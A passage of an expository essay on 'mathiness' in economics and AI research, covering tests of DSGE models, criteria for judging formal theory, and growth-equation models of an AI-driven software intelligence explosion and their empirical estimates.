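For the second check, the two statisticians swapped the labels on the seven real data series, trying all 5,039 wrong orderings. The model might receive wages as "output" and inflation as "consumption". If the model captures how an economy works, the wrong labels should ruin its performance. In *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks*, Shalizi (2022) compared the swap to labelling hares as the predators and lynxes as the prey in a predator-prey model.

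| Measure | Wrong orderings that beat the right one |
|---|---|
| Fit to the first 200 quarters, including the prior | 0% |
| Forecast errors, average percentage change | 38% |
| Forecast errors relative to each series' variance | 51% |
| Probability the model gave to the last 51 quarters | 8% |

On the last measure, the best ordering put output in place of inflation, wages in place of output, inflation in place of consumption and consumption in place of wages. The first row is more favourable to Smets and Wouters than the other three, because the right labels won on the criterion that economists use to estimate the model. But 19 per cent of the wrong orderings came within 10 per cent of the correct one, and economists had written the priors with the right labels in mind. The forecasting results also come from a single period that includes the crisis of 2008–9, after which the correctly labelled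 model kept predicting a strong recovery that never came.

All these numbers are now in doubt. Josh Brault, in a thread that the blog himaginary (2022) reproduced, found that the code multiplied each simulated shock by its standard deviation twice. A price shock that should have had a standard deviation of 0.15 therefore had one of 0.15², or 0.0225. This may explain why the "true" parameters fitted so badly, since they had not generated the data. Brault also found that the code gave the parameter for firms' fixed costs the value meant for the Fed's response to inflation. That mistake is in the solution of the model, so it could also affect the relabelling, though he did not know by how much. In December 2022 Shalizi confirmed that bugs affected every numerical result. He still expected the general pattern to survive, because he and McDonald had seen the same behaviour in the Kydland–Prescott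 model using standard software. But he conceded that readers could sensibly be less confident.

Other modellers had been sceptical from the start. In a Dynare forum thread named after the paper, *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, one contributor said estimating DSGE models on simulated data usually works well, and another pointed to a 2012 study that had done so successfully. A third said everyone knows some parameters are better fixed than estimated. Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022) publicised the results with some relish, but added a correction to the paper's suggestion that nobody had run such simulations before.

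Romer's argument about priors does not need these checks, because it follows from the algebra of identification and from earlier work such as Herbst and Schorfheide's. If a corrected version of the relabelling test gave similar results, it would support the stronger claim that the names in the model do little to connect it with the economy. In a different kind of test, economists fit a simple statistical summary to real data and to data simulated from a DSGE model, then check whether the two differ by more than chance allows. VoxEU reported that the Smets–Wouters model failed such a test.

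Economists still use DSGE models despite this criticism. Guerrón-Quintana and Nason (2025) write that estimating such models with priors is a more integral part of macroeconomists' toolkit than it was when the first edition of their handbook appeared. Researchers also use the Smets–Wouters model as an artificial economy for testing statistical methods, which does not require the model to be true. *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (2024) used it partly because it reproduces the variances and correlations of standard macroeconomic data quite well. *Beyond Validity* (2026) used 5,000 periods of data from the model to examine a common way of recovering monetary policy shocks, which relies on assumptions about the direction in which each variable moves. The recovered shocks produced severely biased estimates of the effects of policy, and the researchers could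 see the bias only because they had generated the true shocks themselves.

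## How to tell mathiness from legitimate formal theory

Calling a paper mathy tells a reader little, because economists have never agreed on a test for mathiness. In the same dispute over Piketty's formula, Romer found mathiness in Piketty and Zucman, while DeLong found it in their critics, Krusell and Smith. Noah Smith, in *Paul Romer on mathiness* (2015), thought nearly all macroeconomic theory was full of mathiness and counted Solow's model as a rare exception.

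It is still possible to put together five working tests from what the critics wrote, although Romer never proposed them as a set:

- Inference: do the stated conclusions follow from the equations and code as written?
- Measurement: does each variable have a referent, a thing in the world that it stands for, with a unit and a way to measure it?
- Identification: could available data fix the parameters that decide the result?
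- Dependence: does the conclusion rest on an unsupported assumption, and does the author tell readers so?
- Correction: when someone shows the authors an error, do they fix it or defend it with words?

### What counts as failing

The inference test is Romer's charge in its narrow sense. An author fails it by writing a sentence that the mathematics does not support, as Lucas and Moll did when they called two economies "observationally equivalent" without adding that this holds only in the very long run. Honest mistakes can also fail the test without being mathiness, which requires a gap between the algebra and the words. The conclusion of Lucas's faulty proof does not follow, for example, but the mistake is in the algebra, where anyone can find it and nobody can argue about what it means.

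The measurement test comes from Romer's complaint about "location" and from Smith's remark, reported by Bruegel, that physicists who write down an equation expect its variables to correspond to real things they can measure and predict. A model fails if its author draws conclusions about actual countries from a variable that nobody could observe. A variable can fail even if it has a unit. Lucas and Moll's long-run growth rate is in per cent per year, but Romer pointed out that it is a limit nobody can observe. Applied too strictly, the test would rule out new ideas, because good measures often come after the theory that uses them. It is fairer to ask what somebody would have to observe to conclude that the variable is larger or smaller.

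The identification test comes from Romer's 2016 attack on macroeconomics. An author fails it by presenting a number as a finding from data when it came from an assumption. But an unidentified parameter is sometimes harmless. In the fish market, records of prices and quantities fixed only the product of the two slopes, bd = 1. We can't use that product to work out how buyers respond to price, but we can use it to prove that b and d are not both greater than 1. The test should count only against conclusions that would change if the parameter took another value the data allow.

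The dependence test goes back to Solow's warning about results that depend on one dubious assumption. DeLong gives a good example in Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, where he points out that Lucas's claim about books and blueprints is true only in models where the return on such capital eventually falls to zero. Suppose people save 20 per cent of output, machines never wear out and the workforce stays the same size. If the output from one more unit of capital falls towards zero, growth dies away. If it never falls below 0.1 units a year, capital grows by at least 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent a year, for ever. An author who reports that growth dies away and leaves out the condition fails the test. Every model depends on some assumption, so a hostile critic could use the test against any of them if it did not also take disclosure into account. An author who states the condition where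 readers will see it passes, even if the condition turns out to be false.

The correction test comes from Romer's complaint that he and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem with their limit, but the two published the claim anyway. Krusell and Smith did better by halving their depreciation rate and rewording their conclusion. This test is the least reliable of the five because it is about people instead of texts. Critics can be wrong, as Romer seems to have been about the 300 million Wal-Marts, and authors who ignore a mistaken critic aren't evading anything. Only Romer's account of his exchange with Lucas and Moll is public. The test is useful after one of the others has revealed a real error, because it helps readers decide how far to trust the same authors on points that are harder to check.

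### Pfleiderer's chameleons

A model can also be legitimate when its author uses it but not when other people do. The Stanford finance scholar Pfleiderer (2020) described how this happens in *Chameleons*, which first circulated in 2014. He starts with a "bookshelf model", which works out what follows from some assumptions and need not be meant to describe the world. In a passage that Foss (2014) quoted at length in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, Pfleiderer calls the model's author Q and the result X. People begin to write "Q shows that X" as shorthand for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions". Then some of them forget the longer version and treat X as a plausible statement about the economy.

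Anyone who now questions the assumptions hears that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X should be taken seriously until data refute it. The model has become a chameleon, which its supporters present as a description of the world when they want to use X and as a logical exercise when someone asks whether the assumptions are true. Boldrin and Levine's work on innovation could easily be used this way. A legislator might read that they "show" society would be better off without patents, and never learn that the efficiency result depends on assuming that a sole supplier ignores her power over the price.

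Pfleiderer's remedy is to compare a model's assumptions with what people already know about the world before applying it, and to set the model aside if the two conflict. He rejects the excuses that a model is elegant or that its assumptions are standard in the literature. This filter takes little effort and needs no new data, but it depends on the user's knowledge, and an assumption that sounds absurd may turn out to be true. Where data exist, a statistical test of the model is better. The filter is most useful for the many models that nobody has been able to test, because people who use it don't give those models the benefit of the doubt.

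The dependence test also has to cover the sentence that people repeat, whether it is in the abstract, a newspaper or a briefing for a minister. Q may have stated every condition in the body of the paper, so a critic who checks only the body could find nothing wrong.

### Lipton and Steinhardt on machine learning

The word entered AI research in 2018, when Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt listed mathiness among four bad habits in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They took examples from well-known researchers and from their own papers. Steinhardt admitted that one of his papers included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm he was proposing but might have made the paper look deep.

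Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. It contains a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is the lowest point overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Neither fact is enough to show mathiness by Romer's standard. The wrong proof is a mistake, and the theorem is padding unless the paper used it to explain why Adam works on neural networks.

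Two other examples come closer to what Romer meant. One paper argued that saddle points, which are level but slope up in some directions and down in others, make networks harder to train than false bottoms do. In support, it stated that in high dimensions nearly all false bottoms are almost as low as the true one. Lipton and Steinhardt found it hard to tell exactly what this meant without a specific theorem. They took it to mean, at least in part, that the gap is typically small, not that it shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. A reader cannot check the statement without knowing which is meant, and Lucas and Moll's phrase had much the same fault. The other example is the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats the rest when averaged over all possible problems. Researchers often cite it to justify methods that come without guarantees, but this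 does not follow, because the theorem does not rule out methods that have them.

Some of the claims that Lipton and Steinhardt criticised under other headings fail the measurement test. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of those signals during training. The paper gave no way to measure this change, yet later authors repeated the explanation as a well-known fact. Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to an equation in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of AI, because it uses "intelligence" and "optimization power" as if each were a single number. They called these "suitcase words", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that carry several meanings.

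Lipton and Steinhardt did not count how many papers have these faults, and they labelled as speculation their belief that the faults were spreading. They also conceded that a faster, messier literature might sometimes make quicker progress. Researchers still cite the debate. For example, *pAI/MSc* (2026), on research in machine-learning theory, lists a blog post about it by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed hype and papers that read like advertisements. Neither such citations nor Eriksson's experiment with the nonsense equation, which measured how readers react to bad mathematics, shows how common the faults are.

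### The case for unrealistic models

One reply to both Pfleiderer's filter and the dependence test is that false assumptions are what make theory useful. Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on method contains a better argument for this than the syllogism Romer reduced it to. Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, reconstruct the argument from Friedman's example of falling bodies. The standard formula falsely assumes a vacuum. It predicts the fall of a compact ball from a roof very well and that of a feather very badly. Whether the assumption is realistic enough depends on what is falling, so the only way to find out is to compare the predictions with what happens. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by its predictions for the things it is meant to explain.

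Gibbard, a philosopher, and Varian, an economist, agreed that there is no independent standard of realism, but objected that economists use models to work out what would happen in new situations. Suppose a formula has accurately predicted a city's bus passenger numbers for years, while fares stayed between £1 and £2, and the council wants to know what would happen if buses were free. The formula's record helps only if the formula worked for a reason that will still hold at a fare of zero, and the council has to look at the assumptions to judge that. The blog post *Chameleon models* (2014) adds that assumptions matter more as the stakes rise. Friedman's test is also limited for long-range forecasts of unprecedented events, because nobody can apply it until the forecast date has passed.

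A more promising defence is that some models distort on purpose. Gibbard and Varian call these *caricatures*, as opposed to approximations, which aim to be as accurate as simplicity allows. The economist Michael Spence wanted to study the idea that employers value a degree because it shows who is able, and not only because of what students learn. He built a model in which education has no effect on workers' productivity. He did not believe this, but assumed it because any real benefit of education would have hidden the effect he was looking for. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues similarly that too much information hides patterns, and that some real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions.

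Gibbard and Varian distinguish good caricatures from misleading ones by their robustness, meaning that the conclusion should survive when someone draws the caricature differently. Sugden (2000) examined this in *Credible Worlds* using two famous models. One is George Akerlof's used-car market, from which Romer took his prediction about mathiness. In this model, the quality of cars is measured in money and spread evenly upwards from zero. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, but only the owner knows its quality. At any price p, owners offer only the cars they value at less than p. The average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay p. No car is sold at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

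Letting quality run from 1 to 10, instead of starting at zero, shows which part of this result is robust. At a price of 3, the cars on offer are worth 2 on average to their owners and 3 to buyers, so two-ninths of all the cars can be sold. If the owners knew no more than the buyers, all of them could be. The complete absence of trade therefore depended on quality starting at zero, but the owners' extra information still reduces trade, and Sugden thinks this weaker claim is the one Akerlof wanted readers to accept. Even the weaker claim fails if buyers value every car at twice what its owner does, because all the cars could then be sold even though only the owners know their quality.

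Sugden's other case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling asked readers to scatter pennies and dimes over an 8 × 8 grid and move any coin that had too few neighbours of its own type. Even if the rule requires only a third of a coin's neighbours to match it, the coins usually end up sharply divided. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. He was fairly confident that a grid of triangles or hexagons would work as well as one of squares.

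But varying a model only leads to more models. Sugden argues that inferring from models to real markets or cities is always an inductive leap, like expecting Cleveland to resemble Baltimore and Detroit. People have more reason to make that leap when the model describes a *credible world*, one that could be real given what they know. He compares this with a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as people might. The model's assumptions have to fit together and fit what is known about causes. A model in which people reason well in one part and badly in another looks as if its author chose the assumptions to get the answer.

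Sugden admits that economists tend to leave gaps in their explicit reasoning when they leap from the model to the real world, and that they use rhetorical devices that hide the gaps. This is very close to Romer's complaint. The difference is how much the author claims. Akerlof wrote that the difficulty of judging quality "may indeed explain" many institutions, which invites readers to make the leap themselves. If he had written that his model proves this explanation, he would have failed the inference test.

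Other theorists ask less of models. *Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) treats them as "theoretical cases" that economists compare with real problems, much as they would compare one real case with another. Rubinstein (2026) sees models as fables and has never thought of them as descriptions of the world or tools for prediction. Reading a model as a fable protects it from refutation, but also means that nobody can get a date or a percentage out of it. In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (2023), Sugden defends work that only explores whether a concept is coherent, such as Robert Aumann's analysis of rational players in games. But he sees little or no scientific value in models built by looking for any assumptions, however unrealistic, that will reconcile an awkward fact with standard theory.

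These defences excuse a model from only some of the tests. Even a fable has to pass the inference test, and its author should still correct errors. The measurement test matters once someone applies the model to an actual case. Gibbard and Varian make this distinction between a model of "firms" and an applied model of General Motors. Identification matters once someone claims that data support a number from the model. A caricature meets the dependence test by being robust, so it fails if its conclusion disappears when its author draws it differently.

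### "Capital" and "location"

The two terms Romer contrasted most sharply do not come out as pure examples of good and bad.

| Test | Solow's "capital" | McGrattan and Prescott's "location" |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Passes within a model that has one good | Algebra passes; the stated reason for tying locations to population does not fit a model with free shipping |
| Measurement | Passes with a reservation, because the value of a mixed stock depends on the rate of profit | Fails; the word has no unit, and population figures stand in for it |
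| Identification | Mixed; a close fit to national accounts is almost guaranteed | Weak; output data alone cannot separate a fixed hidden input from diminishing returns |
| Dependence | Passes; Solow warned about crucial assumptions | Partly fails; the link to population is stated but not supported |
| Correction | No clear case to judge | No public reply to judge |

Measurement separates mathiness from legitimate formal theory most clearly, as Romer thought. The two differ less on identification than he implied, because a strict critic could use Shaikh's result against much of the work economists have built on Solow's model.

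### Guessed inputs and wrong forecasts

Forecasters often have to guess. Suppose a town asks an engineer when its reservoir will run dry. The reservoir holds 900 million litres, and if it loses a net L million litres a year, it will last 900/L years. Nobody has measured L, so she guesses that it is between 30 and 90, says that this is a guess, and reports that the reservoir will last between 10 and 30 years.

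Her answer is unreliable because the available data cannot determine the parameter it depends on. But it isn't mathy, since she claims no more than her arithmetic supports. It would become mathy if she wrote that "the model shows" the reservoir will be dry in 15 years, because she got that figure by guessing L = 60 and dividing, and the sentence presents it as a discovery. Adding twenty more equations would not help if L were still a guess, and it would make the guess harder to find.

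Now suppose the town meters the reservoir for ten years and finds an average loss of 60 million litres a year. With 900 million litres left, the engineer forecasts that it will be dry in 15 years if rainfall stays as it has been. A colleague finds an error in her tables and she corrects it. Her forecast passes all five tests. Several wet years follow, and 15 years later the reservoir is full. She was wrong, and people should reconsider the rainfall assumption, which she had told them to watch. A rival who predicted a full reservoir from a "resilience index" he could not define would have been right, but the town would have learned nothing from him about the next 15 years.

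## Takeoff models built on the equations of idea growth

Takeoff models take their core equation from the growth theory that Romer and Charles Jones built. In that theory, the growth of ideas depends on how much effort goes into finding them and on how many ideas people have already found.

In Romer's 1990 model, as Jones sets it out, the stock of ideas A grows at a rate proportional to the skilled labour in research. A constant number of researchers therefore produces a constant growth rate. This is inconsistent with the data, since research spending has risen steeply over the past 50 to 100 years while productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. Jones changed the equation by multiplying research by A^(−β). If β is above zero, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last.

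AI forecasters use Jones's version with one more exponent. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and let R be research input. Then

growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work side by side. If λ is 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many of them to double the pace. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

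Jones's equation has λ = 1, and he reports β of about 1/4 for computer chips, 1 for individual firms and 3 for the whole economy. These correspond to r = 4, 1 and 1/3. Chips did not improve explosively even with r = 4, because people did most of the research and better chips did not automatically produce more researchers.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI can do everything that a human researcher does, and the stock of hardware stays fixed. Software is nonrival, so one better algorithm makes every copy of the AI cheaper to run. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which means that R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

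growth rate of A = k·A^(λ−β),

where k is another constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, and it fades if r is below 1.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

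| λ | r | Length of tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.54 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.87 years | 13.9 years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into 14.9 years. In the last row, growth slows forever. Yet people living through the first ten doublings would see a thousandfold improvement in both cases, with one taking about twice as long as the other. A theorist who looks only at the limit would miss this similarity. Lucas and Moll had the same difficulty with a growth rate that was a limit.

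The speed of a takeoff depends on the difference λ − β, not on r alone. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group of academics and AI-company researchers, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three areas of AI research, so their r is 1.39. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. With the same r, this would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 37 months if λ were 0.6.

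A λ of 1.40 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own text. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues write that additional researchers face diminishing returns because they may duplicate each other's work. Other modellers rule out values above 1 for that reason. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that intelligence explosion models lack a parameter for how well millions of virtual researchers could divide up their work and combine the results. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that economists have tested these equations on growth of only a few per cent a year.

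### What the main models add

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, presented an early formal model of this kind. Besides software progress, the model includes rising spending on chips, hardware research that improves them, and the gradual automation of research and other work by AI.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, published *GATE* (2025), which embeds AI in a model of the whole economy. It combines a model of how computing power produces better AI, a model of how AI takes over tasks, and a growth model descended from Jones's. In the growth model, companies decide how much to invest and pay a cost for changing that amount quickly. Users can vary the parameters in an online sandbox.

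The research group Forethought narrowed the question to software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, focused on whether r is high enough for progress to accelerate after AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a simulation on the same growth equation. They added the initial jump in speed when the AI researchers start work and the distance to the limits of what software can do on given hardware. Because of those limits, the simulation doesn't reach the infinity shown in the first row of the table. The AI Futures Project's models also belong to this family.

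The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls the explosive growth in Davidson's and similar models a "trivial consequence" of a knife edge. In the economic models it criticises, output races to infinity if a certain exponent is slightly above 1 and levels off if it is slightly below. Takeoff models also have a knife edge, at r = 1. But a conclusion that follows trivially from its assumptions easily passes the inference test, so the objection is about dependence, and the modellers state the condition openly. The table also shows that a small error in r has a limited effect on a forecast covering ten doublings, though it ruins a forecast of the eventual outcome.

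### When computing power is the bottleneck

So far research has needed only researchers. AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use chips, and the hardware is fixed. A common way to include this is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and both equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, the two are poor substitutes. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −1, an infinite number of brilliant researchers could only double research input. With ρ = −0.2, they could raise it 32-fold.

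The second figure is close to one that Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), where ρ = −0.2 caps progress at about 30 times today's pace. This cap would rule out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it could still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose unlimited AI labour arrives at once and makes progress 30 times faster, and β is 0.5. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, returning to the original pace when A has grown 900-fold. By then A has doubled nearly ten times, in the time that 2.8 doublings would have taken at the original pace.

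Economists often describe substitution by the elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for poor substitutes. Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, notes that Davidson's 2023 model, *GATE* and a third model set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labour in whole economies. If the same values applied to experiments and researchers, the formula above would cap research input at two to four times today's level. But nobody has shown that these economy-wide estimates apply to substitution between chips and researchers in a laboratory.

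Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck by pointing out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more experiments. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a given size. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies use each efficiency gain to train more powerful models, the experiments grow in size as fast as the capacity to run them.

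A comment under Davidson's post uses history to argue against severe bottlenecks. Computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and human labour on frontier research by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should now be the bottleneck because it grew less, and AI could supply more of it. The argument fails if the relevant input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, because training runs have also grown enormously.

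### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, so if computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of computing power to staff should rise by σ per cent.

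In Whitfill and Wu's first version, the input is raw computing power, and they estimate σ at 2.58. Research labour can then replace computing power, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. In the second version, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the frontier models, and they estimate σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

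| Data used | σ with raw computing power | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every variation, with substitutes in the first column and complements in the second. The last row contradicts this, because its first-column estimate is 0.89, and by their own dividing line a value below 1 means complements. The estimate is too close to 1 for the data to show which side the true value is on. This is a small example of the gap between words and results that Romer complained about, though anyone can see it by reading the table.

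The second column has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments a company can run is the ratio of the two, so it never changes in their data. The regression is supposed to estimate how companies trade staff against experiments, but only the staff numbers vary. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed over time. Epoch AI later cast doubt on the one-third figure by estimating that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which leaves far more for experiments. Using the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did.

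Romer's invented data on wages and hours gave different slopes depending on an assumption he could not test. Whitfill and Wu's results also depend on an untested assumption, about what counts as an input. But they pass the dependence test, which an economist who published only the first column would fail, because they report both results side by side and warn readers that the sample is small and involves guesswork.

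### Estimates of r

Most estimates of r rely on a property of the core equation. If research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of A can stay constant only if λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A. It follows that

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R.

If efficiency and research input both double every year, r is 1. The same data would fit λ = β = 0.5 or λ = β = 2, so researchers can estimate r from steady growth, but not λ or β separately. To estimate those, and therefore how quickly a takeoff would accelerate, they need data from periods when growth sped up or slowed down.

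Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that software research rarely has frequent data over time. Computer chess does, and Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI used that data for one of the first estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of authors on published papers as a measure of research input. The table adapts a comparison from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

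| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |

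Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The rows are also not independent, because the two Forethought papers draw heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's figures when they write that the evidence suggests diminishing returns "would not prevent an intelligence explosion". They mention the limited data and stylised assumptions in the same sentence, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals in their notes extend well below 1. "Might not" would therefore have been a better summary than "would not".

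The estimate of r depends as much on the measure of research input as on the measure of efficiency. If the number of authors grew twice as fast as the research effort that actually improved AI, the true r would be twice the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if the count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped.

Most estimates also use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. But the argument that R rises in proportion to A is simple arithmetic only for inference efficiency, the computing power needed to run a finished model. Better training gives a company a more capable AI instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. Tadepalli illustrates the objection with Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT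 models. Treating research input as a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than he is.

### Algorithms that need larger computers

The estimates come from years in which computing power and algorithms improved together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why this is a problem. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement computing power does not explain, much as economists calculate Solow's residual. The usual assumption is

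C = A·T,

where C is AI capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power for training. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T)·T,

in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to exploit them.

The two formulas give identical numbers as long as T is at least as large as A. If A and T both rise from 1 to 10, capability rises from 1 to 100 under both formulas. If T then stays at 10, as a software-only takeoff requires, and AI researchers raise A to 1,000, the first formula gives a capability of 10,000, while the second still gives 100. No amount of data from the period when A and T rose together could show which formula would hold once T stopped rising.

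In experiments, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, at different scales, and found that much of the progress depended on scale. By Tadepalli's account, they explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more at larger scale. The part that does not depend on scale therefore grew by only about 9 per cent a year. Dividing that rate by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff gives an r of about 0.1. His preferred source, the falling price of running open models at a fixed standard, gives an r of about 1.4. He pools these two estimates with two others to reach 1.07.

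Other corrections raise r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, argues that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too conservative, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. It also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. AI researchers on fixed hardware might continue that kind of progress easily or hardly at all, depending on how much human work the data require.

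### Two calculations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is r
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable
- the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, converted so that each extra point is a fixed percentage gain. They put r at 1, since algorithms and research inputs both seemed to triple each year, and the third number at about 6.5. The condition is then met if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI while the company's models rose by 16 points. That is about 9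 per cent a point, below the required 15, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, though the feedback seems to be strengthening.

They call this a rough calculation, and the result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. One estimate in their survey is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent figure would exceed. They believe engineers overstate their gains, and correcting for this would bring the figure back below the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the spending data needed to calculate the growth of research inputs properly. Cunningham and colleagues use Euler's theorem to weight each input by its share of spending, but they found no public figures on what the companies spend on running AI for research.

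Tadepalli splits the single variable A into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more tasks. The returns to each must exceed 1, and he estimates them at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

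He then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges in the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect ranges he chose. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, the input on which Whitfill and Wu found opposite answers. Treating the 49 per cent as even odds of an explosion would keep the result but drop the assumptions, which is the mistake Pfleiderer warned about.

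### The case for publishing the equations anyway

The modellers have a good reply to the identification test. They use the equations to find out which quantity matters, and they publish wide ranges for it. In Tadepalli's simulation, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth led to one. Without the model, few people would have guessed that the falling cost of running AI matters more than the growing length of tasks it can handle.

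This reply works for conditional claims such as "If r stays above 1 and experiments do not become a bottleneck, progress will accelerate," which follows from the equations whatever the data show. It also works for the claim that an explosion is possible, since values of r above 1 fit the evidence. It does not work for claims that an explosion is likely or will happen by a certain date, because those would change with other values of r and σ that the data also allow. Publishing a range of values therefore helps only if the conclusions reflect that range.

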